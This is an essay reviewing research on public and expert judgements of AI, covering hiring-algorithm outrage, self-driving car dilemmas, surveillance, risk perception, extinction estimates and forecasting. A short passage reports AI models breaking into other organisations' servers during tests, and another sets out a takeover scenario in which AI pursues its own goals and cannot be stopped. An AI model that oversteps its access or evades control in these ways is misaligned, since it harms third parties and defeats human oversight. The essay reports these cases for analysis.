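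| Increase | 48.7 | 40.9 |

The news caused a smaller increase in outrage when the company used a program, but these participants had been angrier from the start because they disliked that it used a program for hiring. That company ended up facing at least as much anger as the other. Participants who compared two such companies side by side did judge the one with the program slightly less harshly. They also gave a company less credit for treating women well if a program had done the screening. In the last experiment, people were less likely to hold the company legally liable when a program had discriminated.

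Bigman and colleagues think that people are less outraged at a program than at a person because they see the program as less prejudiced. Once the researchers accounted for how prejudiced participants thought the screener was, the difference in outrage disappeared. To test this explanation, they varied what participants read about the programmers. The table shows average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

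| Who discriminated | Outrage |
|---|---|
| A human | 5.85 |
| A program written by a company known for sexism | 5.83 |
| A program, with no information about its makers | 5.52 |
| A program written by a company known for treating women equally | 4.96 |

When people had reason to think badly of a machine's makers, the machine's role in causing the outcome did not weaken their outrage. This counts against the idea that machines simply lead people to overlook the humans behind them. But learning that a company pays women less is itself a reason for anger, whatever its program does.

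Another experiment avoided that problem by describing the program either as a calculating tool or as something with humanlike tastes and opinions. Participants saw more prejudice in the humanlike program (60 out of 100, compared with 46), but they were no more outraged by what it did (52 in both groups). If perceived prejudice causes outrage, they should have been more outraged by the humanlike program. Bigman and colleagues suggest that something else about the humanlike description made people more forgiving, but did not identify it.

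Whether the weaker outrage is an error depends on what outrage should respond to. If it should respond to ill will, people are right to feel less of it towards a program, which has none. If it should respond to harm, it should be just as strong, since the rejected women lose the same jobs. A program can also do more harm than a person. If a specialist rates 2,000 applications a year, a program rates 100,000 for fifty companies, and both mark women down equally, the program harms fifty times as many women.

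Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at discrimination by a human and by a program. Ignorance of the technology therefore does not seem to cause the gap. The employees who knew more may have been aware that programs often learn to discriminate from old hiring records, without anyone intending it.

### Who should the car save?

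People who reason by folk consequentialism judge an act by a simple count of its good and bad results, so intentions matter less to them. Laakasuo and colleagues give the example of people who argue that self-driving cars will save lives overall, so companies may test them on public roads even if the tests kill a few people. The researchers object that the benefits are hard to estimate and that other road users have not agreed to take part in the experiment, which no university ethics board would approve on these terms.

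Their other main example fits less well. They blame "vulgar consequentialism" for a car that protects its passenger over a pedestrian because no other kind would sell. But the manufacturer is weighing sales rather than lives, and a person who counts every life equally would object to the car if it killed two pedestrians to save one passenger.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans about what they want self-driving cars to do. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people saved.

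Participants were reluctant to buy the kind of car they considered moral. In the third survey, some imagined riding with a family member and still rated the sacrifice as moral. They then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice both the participant and the family member. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points between several ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy.

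These answers are consistent with each other, though they can look hypocritical. Suppose a person knows that she will be one of the eleven people in such an accident, but not which one. Her chance of dying is 10 in 11 if the car protects its passenger and 1 in 11 if it saves the greater number, so she should want everyone to have cars that save the greater number. But when she buys a car, her choice affects only the accidents in which she is the passenger, and in those a protective car is safer for her. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each buyer gains by choosing a car that would leave everyone worse off if everyone chose it. A buyer who puts her own life first may be selfish, but she has not necessarily made a mistake in reasoning.

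A law could require every car to save the greater number, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if this reluctance delays the adoption of safer cars, it could cause more deaths than the law would prevent. In the fifth survey, participants also rated a sacrifice as about equally moral whether a human driver or a program made it (a median of 70 in both cases).

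Later work supports the preference for saving more people but is less informative about self-interest. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had participants drive a virtual car. Drivers generally spared as many virtual people as possible, and one condition involved sacrificing themselves. Because nobody's life was at stake, the experiment cannot show what people would do in a real car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) re-examines the third survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. Participants who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred the one that minimised casualties. Since most cars carry only a driver, the dilemma may be milder in practice than the figures for families suggest.

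The purchase questions also make the danger seem larger than it is. A person who has just imagined her car killing her and her child is likely to rate that car badly, even if this is very unlikely to happen. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such situations are rare, and say that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) likewise warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys.

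### Opposition that ignores consequences

Some people refuse to judge AI by its results. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, reports that between 6% and 44% of participants in representative samples of Americans opposed AI, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said that they would remain opposed whatever the consequences, that using AI a little for that purpose was as wrong as using it a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. Psychologists treat such answers as signs of a moral conviction.

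People with such convictions are a substantial minority of the public. If 44% of people oppose an application and just over half of those opponents would do so whatever the consequences, this group makes up a little more than 22% of the public. For an application that 6% oppose, the same calculation gives about 3%.

The researchers also found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's moral reactions to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. In these samples, people who moralised one application tended to moralise the others, whereas someone who weighed each product separately might object to an AI lawyer for its mistakes but not to AI art. Most of the people who moralised these applications nevertheless gave practical reasons for their opposition.

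Moralising AI also predicted behaviour. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back, some after 75 days and others after 573, for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is better evidence than another questionnaire, though people who moralise AI may also have had less practice with it.

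News coverage follows a similar pattern. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary in which researchers report that 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 contained at least as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified food. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines show how journalists write, but readers may not share their views.

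An opponent of AI who ignores consequences may still be rational. Suppose an illustrator objects to AI art because companies trained the programs on artists' work without permission. The pleasure the pictures give millions of people would not answer her objection, just as the number of patients saved does not justify taking a man's organs. Laakasuo and colleagues use the organ example to criticize people who consider only consequences. If they are right that other things matter too, it is not a mistake to hold a moral objection that consequences do not outweigh.

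People can also sincerely believe the practical reasons they give. A vegetarian who would refuse meat even if it were good for her may still believe that it is unhealthy. The survey question is hard to answer too, because a person who distrusts AI may be unable to imagine that it is safe, much as some Germans seemed unable to imagine that AI had given them better relationships.

The researchers have their own views on this. In his introduction to *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), Inzlicht calls AI a normal technology and complains that smart people lose their minds when someone praises it. Oldemburgo de Mello is more cautious, agreeing that a moral objection to AI could be reasonable and asking whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things.

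Most people's ethical judgements seem to depend on results. In *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 323 people in the Arab Gulf states and 316 in the UK about four uses of AI. Participants who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, and those who expected more positive change had fewer. When a failure would have serious consequences, expected benefits also weakened the link between perceived risk and ethical concern. These findings are averages, so there may still be a minority whom no benefit would persuade.

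### Whose crimes a program looks for

Laakasuo and colleagues argue that people value members of their own group more than outsiders because humans evolved in small, competing groups. In their view, this "us and them" bias leads people to accept AI surveillance programs that profile criminals as long as they associate the crimes with other groups, and to become more lenient when their own group is the target.

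The main example Laakasuo and colleagues give compares drug possession with tax evasion. Police in the United States have used programs to predict which neighbourhoods will have the most crime, then searched people there for cannabis. Financial crime does more damage overall, according to the researchers, but few people think of it as a threat to their security. The researchers report that the institutions overseeing one European government's finances blocked a program that was ready to search tax records for evaders.

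Predictions of crime can also seem to confirm themselves. Suppose one person in ten carries cannabis in both a poor district and a rich one. The police search 900 people in the poor district and 100 in the rich one, and find cannabis on 90 people in the poor district and 10 in the rich one. A program that learns from these arrests will rate the poor district as nine times worse and send more officers there. Residents of the rich district, who see only the arrest figures, may sincerely believe that the program is fair.

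The evidence that people judge surveillance by group loyalty is indirect. The research that Laakasuo and colleagues cite for it concerns punishment, including the treatment of non-citizens in US criminal courts, and does not involve AI. Their account of the tax program comes from books by Yanis Varoufakis, who was a party to the dispute as Greek finance minister. Even if the account is accurate, it concerns decisions by officials and creditors, who could have had reasons other than group loyalty.

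*How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Utz, 2024) comes closer to testing the claim about surveillance. It reports two online experiments on whether egocentric bias affects how people judge algorithms that discriminate, but people might react differently to being watched. To test the claim itself, researchers could describe the same surveillance program to everyone and vary only whether it searches for offenders in the participant's own group. They would have to keep the crime the same, because a person who wants more surveillance of burglars than of tax evaders may simply be more afraid of burglars.

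### Selling safety to cautious people

Laakasuo and colleagues think fear makes surveillance easier to sell. They divide people roughly into an adventurous minority and a cautious majority who are more sensitive to fear and disgust and care more about authority and local norms. They suggest that companies market many AI systems as protection from other people because most customers are cautious. People who do not understand these systems may then accept them "for their own safety", even if the systems damage democracy.

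They illustrate this with the film *Minority Report* (2002), in which the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The problem with such a system is that it also flags innocent people, who are called false positives. In a hypothetical city of one million people, 100 will commit a serious crime this year. A program that classifies 99% of people correctly would flag 99 of these future criminals, but also 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Only about 1% of the people it flags would have committed a crime. A resident who hears "99% accurate" and thinks only of her own safety could easily miss this.

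The claim that safety marketing wins over cautious people is conjecture. The marketing works that Laakasuo and colleagues cite cover subjects such as fire safety for older people, and none tests whether a message about safety makes people accept AI surveillance. A survey on a related trait, conservatism, suggests the opposite. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that people who were one standard deviation more conservative saw 0.14 standard deviations more risk in medical diagnosis by AI and 0.22 more in driverless cars. These links are weak, and conservatism is not the same as caution. Also, neither product is sold as protection from criminals, so someone who distrusts a driverless car might still welcome a camera that recognises burglars.

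### Why women see more risk in AI

Caution may help explain why women tend to see more risk in AI than men do. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Participants rated whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits on a ten-point scale, and women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. The women's average was about 11% higher, but both were near the middle of the scale.

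The researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so neither choice is a mistake. Women were more likely than men to avoid risk. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men and women who were willing to gamble saw similar risk in AI, and that a clear gap appeared only among people who were unwilling to gamble.

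Borwein and colleagues also tested this with an experiment about a company that adopts generative AI, varying the probability that this would benefit its workforce overall. Women's support for adoption fell more steeply than men's as that probability fell. Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, describes women as more sceptical only when the economic outcome is uncertain. A woman and a man who agree about the odds can therefore still disagree about whether to adopt AI, because she wants better odds before accepting the risk.

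The researchers' other explanation is that AI threatens women's work more than men's. If so, women who see more risk in AI may be judging their own situation correctly. But the researchers inferred exposure to this threat from education and occupation, and did not observe who lost work to AI.

Other surveys have also found that women are more wary of AI in general, but not that they worry more about their jobs. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* reports that women were more anxious about AI, felt they knew less about it and used it less. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, women were more afraid of machines rebelling against humans (an average of 3.10, compared with 2.95 for men), while men were slightly more anxious about being replaced at work (2.95, and 2.83 for women). If women were more wary mainly because they were more exposed to job losses, they should have been more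 anxious than men about being replaced.

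## Are these judgements errors? Three standards compared

Women see more risk in AI than men do, but we cannot tell from this difference alone whether women overestimate the risk or men underestimate it. That requires a standard such as expert opinion, logic or later events, and each has serious weaknesses for judging how dangerous AI is.

### Expert opinion

Expert opinion is a good standard when experts agree and have been right before. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold is making a mistake by this standard, because doctors agree that antibiotics do not work on viruses and have tested this. Experts do not agree on whether AI threatens humanity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they also have no track record of predicting when AI will match general human abilities, because this would be a new kind of event.

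In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% the year before, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that experts have no consensus on this question.

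A smaller survey found even wider disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about a similar catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

Experts who disagree this much can still agree on what to do. Price used aviation to set a rough limit of 1 in 10 million for an acceptable risk of extinction. An estimate of 1% is 100,000 times that limit, so a researcher who says 1% and one who says 25% both have reason to want the risk reduced.

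Whether the public looks too fearful or too calm beside these researchers depends on whether people answer in words or percentages. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% would hardly call it likely, so by this measure the public is more afraid than the typical researcher. But when Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for a percentage, the median answer for extinction from any cause this century was 5%, lower than the researchers' figure for AI alone. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the researchers' question set no date and also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

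### Warnings and dissent

In the same YouGov survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was likely to advance beyond human control. Some leading experts share this fear. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals, decide what happens on Earth and cannot be stopped. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because they will be more careful.

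Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, introduced Christiano's lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), Hinton took from them that AI might become smarter than people within 18 months. He called this terrifying and planned to tell government leaders about it. He had earlier put the risk of extinction by AI within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

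Neither man claims to have calculated his figure. Christiano says there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to consult, so any number is a subjective opinion. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Their warnings show that a lay person who fears losing control of AI is not going against expert opinion. They are weaker evidence that the fear is correct, and the public's agreement adds little further evidence, since many people may be afraid because they heard these experts on the news.

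Other experts think the fear is exaggerated. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees a greater danger in a few organisations controlling AI and, through it, the information everyone receives. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, calls talk of extinction closer to science fiction than science and wants engineers to work on practical problems such as better testing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she warns that unreliable AI models could cause catastrophic failures if they helped to run nuclear systems.

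Khlaaf's demand for evidence is fair, but a lack of measurements does not support a low estimate any more than a high one. There is also some evidence about control. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations. The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* adds that some observers say people had switched off some of the safeguards. A break-in during a test is very far from a takeover, but it does show that AI systems can do serious things nobody asked them to do, which is part of what the public fears.

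Each side also suspects the other's motives. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes the investor Steve Eisman, who thinks that AI companies are inventing a crisis so that regulation will protect them from competitors. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) mentions that a sense of urgency helps some safety organisations raise money. But when Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's 10% in September 2026 as not grounded in science, he was running Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. These interests are a reason to check what experts say, but they don't show who is right, because a person can profit from saying something true.

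### Are AI ethicists too alarmed?

Experts may rely on the same shortcuts as everyone else. Bracanović (2026) makes this argument about professional AI ethicists in *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*. He thinks they treat too many developments in AI as urgent moral problems, and he attributes this to three evolved tendencies.

The first mistake is to see agents where there are none. AI ethicists read a great deal about AI and use chatbots in their work, and their training as philosophers makes them receptive to strange ideas such as artificial moral agents. Bracanović points out that they often write as if AI systems had beliefs and intentions. He thinks even engineers make this mistake. In 2022, for example, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had gained a kind of awareness.

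The second tendency is to treat whatever provokes strong feelings as a moral matter. In experiments he cites, people condemned harmless violations of food and sexual taboos but could not say what was wrong with them. He sees signs of the same tendency in the range of topics that AI ethics covers, from employment to animal rights, and in its treatment of old problems as new. For example, criminals can use AI to fake a video for blackmail, but blackmail was already considered wrong.

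The third is to notice, remember and spread news about threats and wrongdoing, because our ancestors needed to know whom they could trust. Bracanović found 938 publications on the ethics of self-driving cars since 2010, or about 59 a year, compared with about 25 a year on the ethics of cloning since 1997. Ordinary road traffic kills more than a million people a year, but ethicists have written relatively little about it.

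He adds three reasons why these tendencies should be especially strong in AI ethics:

- Some of the questions are new, and their novelty makes neighbouring questions seem new as well.
- Expertise offers little protection. In one experiment, professional philosophers changed their verdicts on familiar moral cases depending on the order in which they read them, just as other people did.
- Careers depend on finding problems. An ethicist in a project with engineers is usually there to identify risks, and one who keeps reporting that everything is fine will soon have no work.

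Bracanović admits that no study has examined whether AI ethicists are prone to seeing agents that are not there. He calls his overall case indirect and circumstantial, and offers hypotheses for others to test.

A larger problem is that he does not establish that AI ethicists are too alarmed. That would require a separate measure of how much alarm AI deserves, and he says he does not aim to decide which issues are overrated. Publication counts cannot provide this measure. Ethicists may write more about self-driving cars than about human cloning because companies are putting the cars on public roads, while no company sells human cloning.

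He does appeal to events once. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Nobody paused, and he notes that the predicted disasters did not happen. But suppose the true risk of disaster was 10% over thirty years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first three years safely would then be

0.9^(3/30) = 0.99

Three quiet years are therefore what both an alarmed ethicist and a relaxed one should have expected.

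The argument about careers is the strongest part of his case. It does not depend on any theory of evolution, and researchers could test it by comparing ethicists who have permanent jobs with ethicists whose funding depends on finding problems. It also applies to people with the opposite incentive, such as engineers whose bonuses depend on releasing a product on time.

### One evolutionary argument, two conclusions

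Laakasuo and colleagues also start from the idea that Stone Age minds are poorly suited to AI, but while Bracanović thinks people are too alarmed, they argue in places that people are not cautious enough. They think that people trust complicated devices because these seem to exist for our benefit, and that dreams of a perfect future make people less careful.

Both could be right. He writes about professional ethicists and they write mostly about the public, and the same person can worry too much about a robot uprising and too little about her phone. But it is suspicious that one style of argument can support either conclusion so easily. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed many mental tendencies, some of which would make people fear AI and some of which would make them trust it. The theory does not specify how strong each tendency is today or which ones a chatbot triggers, so writers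 can pick the tendencies that fit what they already believe about whether people are too afraid or not afraid enough.

Researchers have used the tendency to see minds in machines to explain both fear of AI and obedience to it. Bracanović uses agency detection to explain why ethicists find AI threatening. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that airline staff obeyed an algorithm because they saw it as an authority with an unbiased mind. If seeing a mind in a machine can lead people either to fear it or to obey it, we cannot predict their reaction just from evidence that they see one.

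Critics of evolutionary psychology have long complained that its explanations are easy to invent once the facts are known. Bracanović acknowledges substantial criticism of the field, citing a 2005 book by the philosopher David Buller, but defends it as a productive research programme. He describes a core of shared assumptions, such as the idea that natural selection shaped the mind's mechanisms, and a set of more specific hypotheses that researchers can change when they fail. The core could therefore be true even if the hypothesis about AI ethicists is false, so evidence for the core lends that hypothesis little support.

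A useful test would have to predict the direction of the error. Researchers could give two groups of ethicists the same description of a hiring program, illustrated with a humanlike robot for one group and a spreadsheet for the other. If agency detection causes alarm, the first group should rate the program as more dangerous. That result would show that the picture affects their judgement, but not which group was closer to the truth.

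### Logic

Anyone can apply the standard of logic without trusting experts, by checking whether two judgements are consistent. Experts sometimes fail this check. In the survey by AI Impacts, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should not be 56 years after the first.

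According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, different participants answered the two questions in the 2023 round, so the contradiction may not be in any one person's views. The cause of the gap was unknown, but the paper suggests that the wording probably mattered if the two questions describe the same event. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi considers another possibility, that the researchers expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. In that case, they were answering a question about what society will allow, and both dates can be right.

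If the dates do conflict, logic alone cannot determine which one to give up. The researchers could change the second date to 2042, change the first to 2098, or choose any other single date for both. Each option would be consistent, and each could be wrong. Using the average, 2070, would also remove the contradiction, but that doesn't make 2070 more likely to be correct.

The same is true of a lay person who thinks that AI will probably destroy humanity but does nothing about it. Unless she feels powerless, her belief and her behaviour conflict, and she could resolve the conflict by becoming an activist or by deciding that the danger is small. It is also easy to be consistent but wrong, for example by being certain that AI will never do anything important.

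### Later events

Comparing predictions with what later happened gives a clearer answer, at least for predictions of how capable AI would become. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world politics, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though slightly.

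| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
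| AI solves a major unsolved mathematical problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

These misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. AI progress sped up after 2024, and anyone who did not expect the faster trend to last would have been wrong about mathematics, software and revenue at once. The record also covers only a year and a half, and forecasters who have learned from it may now make a different mistake.

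Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do, but the public still expects the slowest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the three groups estimated when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

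Lay people who thought AI was overhyped were wrong by this standard. Laakasuo and colleagues worried that people expect too much of AI, but the public has recently underestimated its abilities.

### From capability to harm

Someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about how much harm it will cause. The chance of a disaster from powerful AI is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that it then causes a disaster. Suppose two people in 2024 both think there is a 20% chance of powerful AI by 2030. The first thinks such an AI would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and the second thinks the chance would be 5%. Rapid progress then persuades both to raise their estimate for powerful AI by 2030 to 90%.

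| | Chance of disaster by 2030, as judged in 2024 | After the news about progress |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| Second person | 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% | 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% |

Both should become more worried, but they still disagree by a factor of ten, and news about progress cannot show which is right. Forecasters have also been better at predicting some of AI's effects than its abilities. Todd notes that most expected no large changes in employment or economic output by now, and there have been none.

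It is very hard to check predictions of extinction against events. If one expert says that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in the next ten years and another says 25%, ten safe years would fit both estimates. A person who began by trusting the two equally should end up giving the first a probability of

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.75) = 57%

After ten years, she would know little more than when she started, and if extinction did occur, nobody would be left to learn from it.

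Predictions of smaller catastrophes are easier to test. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. They gave 18 of these a chance of more than 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030, which could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or very serious damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be below

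0.9^18 = 15%

So if 2030 ends without any such catastrophe, the experts were probably too pessimistic. The test is weaker because the risks are not really independent. People will also argue about what counts as very serious damage to democracy.

### What risk figures leave out

Expert estimates and later events both measure how much harm something does. Lay people may mean more than that when they call something risky. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied the inverse pattern between risk and benefit with Alhakami, is the best-known defender of this view. In studies that began in the 1970s, he and his colleagues asked experts and lay people to rate the risks of many activities and technologies. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people's ratings did not, even though their estimates of the deaths were often reasonable. Some groups rated nuclear power the greatest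 risk on the list while expecting it to kill very few people in a normal year.

Lay people were also responding to other features of a hazard, such as whether people chose to be exposed to it, whether they could control it, whether the people at risk also got the benefits, and whether it could kill many people at once. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that each side can learn from the other.

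This defence applies well to AI. Suppose two towns use the same program to decide who receives housing benefit, and it wrongly rejects 200 of every 10,000 applicants in both. The first town held a public vote on the program and lets applicants appeal to a human official. The second introduced it in secret and allows no appeals. A resident who considers the second town's system worse need not be mistaken about the number of errors. She may object that nobody asked her, or that she can't challenge a decision about her own home. Many of the Germans whom Brauner and colleagues surveyed seem to have had similar concerns, since respondents most often chose human control as the main aim of AI governance.

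The usual reply, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made to Slovic, is that people who misjudge a risk are often wrong about the facts. Sunstein has also warned that governments that follow public fears may spend money on small dangers while large ones go on killing people. If the resident says that the second town's program mistakenly rejects twice as many people as the first town's, she is wrong, even if she has a good objection to the secrecy. The woman who trusted her hospital's tumour program because she liked its purpose made the same kind of mistake in the other direction.

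The two kinds of judgement can be hard to separate, because control also affects how much harm occurs. If half of the people whom the first town wrongly rejects win their appeals, 100 of every 10,000 applicants end up without the benefit they deserve, compared with 200 in the second town. The resident's demand for an appeal is then based partly on fairness and partly on a correct belief that appeals reduce harm. A survey that measures only how "risky" people think the program is would combine these reasons into one number. Researchers could learn more by asking people how many mistakes they expect the program to make, how many of these they expect an official to correct, and whether they would accept the program if both estimates were right.

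## How public judgements reach policy

A public judgement of AI has to pass through several steps to become policy, and it can fail at any of them. For example, a resident who thinks her town's housing software is unfair has to favour some rule, such as a right to appeal to a human official, and press the council for it, and the council has to agree. Researchers know most about the first step, from seeing a risk or benefit to holding a view on policy, and much less about the later steps.

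### From perceived risk to support for a rule

The survey in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) contradicted the paper's prediction that people who see more risk in military AI would want less of it. In January 2026, the researchers asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. These included searching satellite images for enemy supply routes, picking possible targets for air strikes, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the defence system least appropriate, though its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

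Participants also answered questions about AI in general, war and world politics. For each scale, the table shows how much predicted support for the six uses changes when a participant scores one point higher and their other answers stay the same.

| One more point on | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Benefits of AI to society | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use military force | +0.17 |
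| Risks of AI to society | +0.10 |
| Confidence in international rules | +0.10 |
| Opposition in principle to machines that decide to kill | −0.01 |

Perceived benefit had the largest weight, as it did in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues. But people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, even in systems that kill without human intervention. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own army to have AI because it is dangerous and a rival may get it first. Others may see AI as powerful in general and so expect both more good and more harm from it.

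Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. This would explain another failed prediction, that people with confidence in international rules would see less need for military AI. But it does not explain why trust in major powers, rated on the same kind of scale, had almost no relation to support for military AI. The survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether a campaign about the dangers of AI would make military AI more popular.

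People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept the autonomous weapon, but no less willing to accept the six uses taken together.

People's opinions about a particular use of AI may also depend more on what they think of AI in general than on the use itself. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025. Participants read about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI program about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another program mediates without a human judge. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 their agreement that the benefits of each use outweigh its risks. The averages were almost identical, at 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation. Yet the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, puts only mediation in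 its high-risk category.

People who thought AI was fairer were more favourable to both uses. Each extra point on the fairness scale went with 0.27 more points for legal advice and 0.31 more for mediation. Their views on the fairness of the German legal system made no measurable difference, although people who distrust the courts might be expected to welcome an alternative. The link with AI's fairness is less informative than it looks, because the researchers measured perceived fairness by asking whether AI's recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Agreeing with this is close to saying that AI is suitable for legal advice. Even with age, education, politics and other factors included, the model explained only about 11% of the differences in how favourable people were.

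The participants' reasons are more useful to a legislator than their ratings, because an average rating of 3.28 doesn't show what a law should require. Participants named 17 kinds of risk and 8 kinds of benefit in AI legal advice, and errors were the risk they named most often. Some were also concerned about the lack of a human element, such as empathy, which was the second most common concern about mediation. Others would accept AI if a lawyer or judge checked its work, a condition that a legislator can write into law.

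The answers probably also depend on the case. Germans surveyed by Brauner and colleagues considered AI that administers justice very risky and not useful, but a rent dispute has lower stakes than a criminal trial.

### Failures that people do not see

People are unlikely to ask for rules against failures they do not notice. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios covering 12 kinds of failure and gave each participant one at random. In one scenario, a person asks Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and the recipe contains nuts. In another, a bored user asks for fun places to visit and receives a real person's name, address and phone number.

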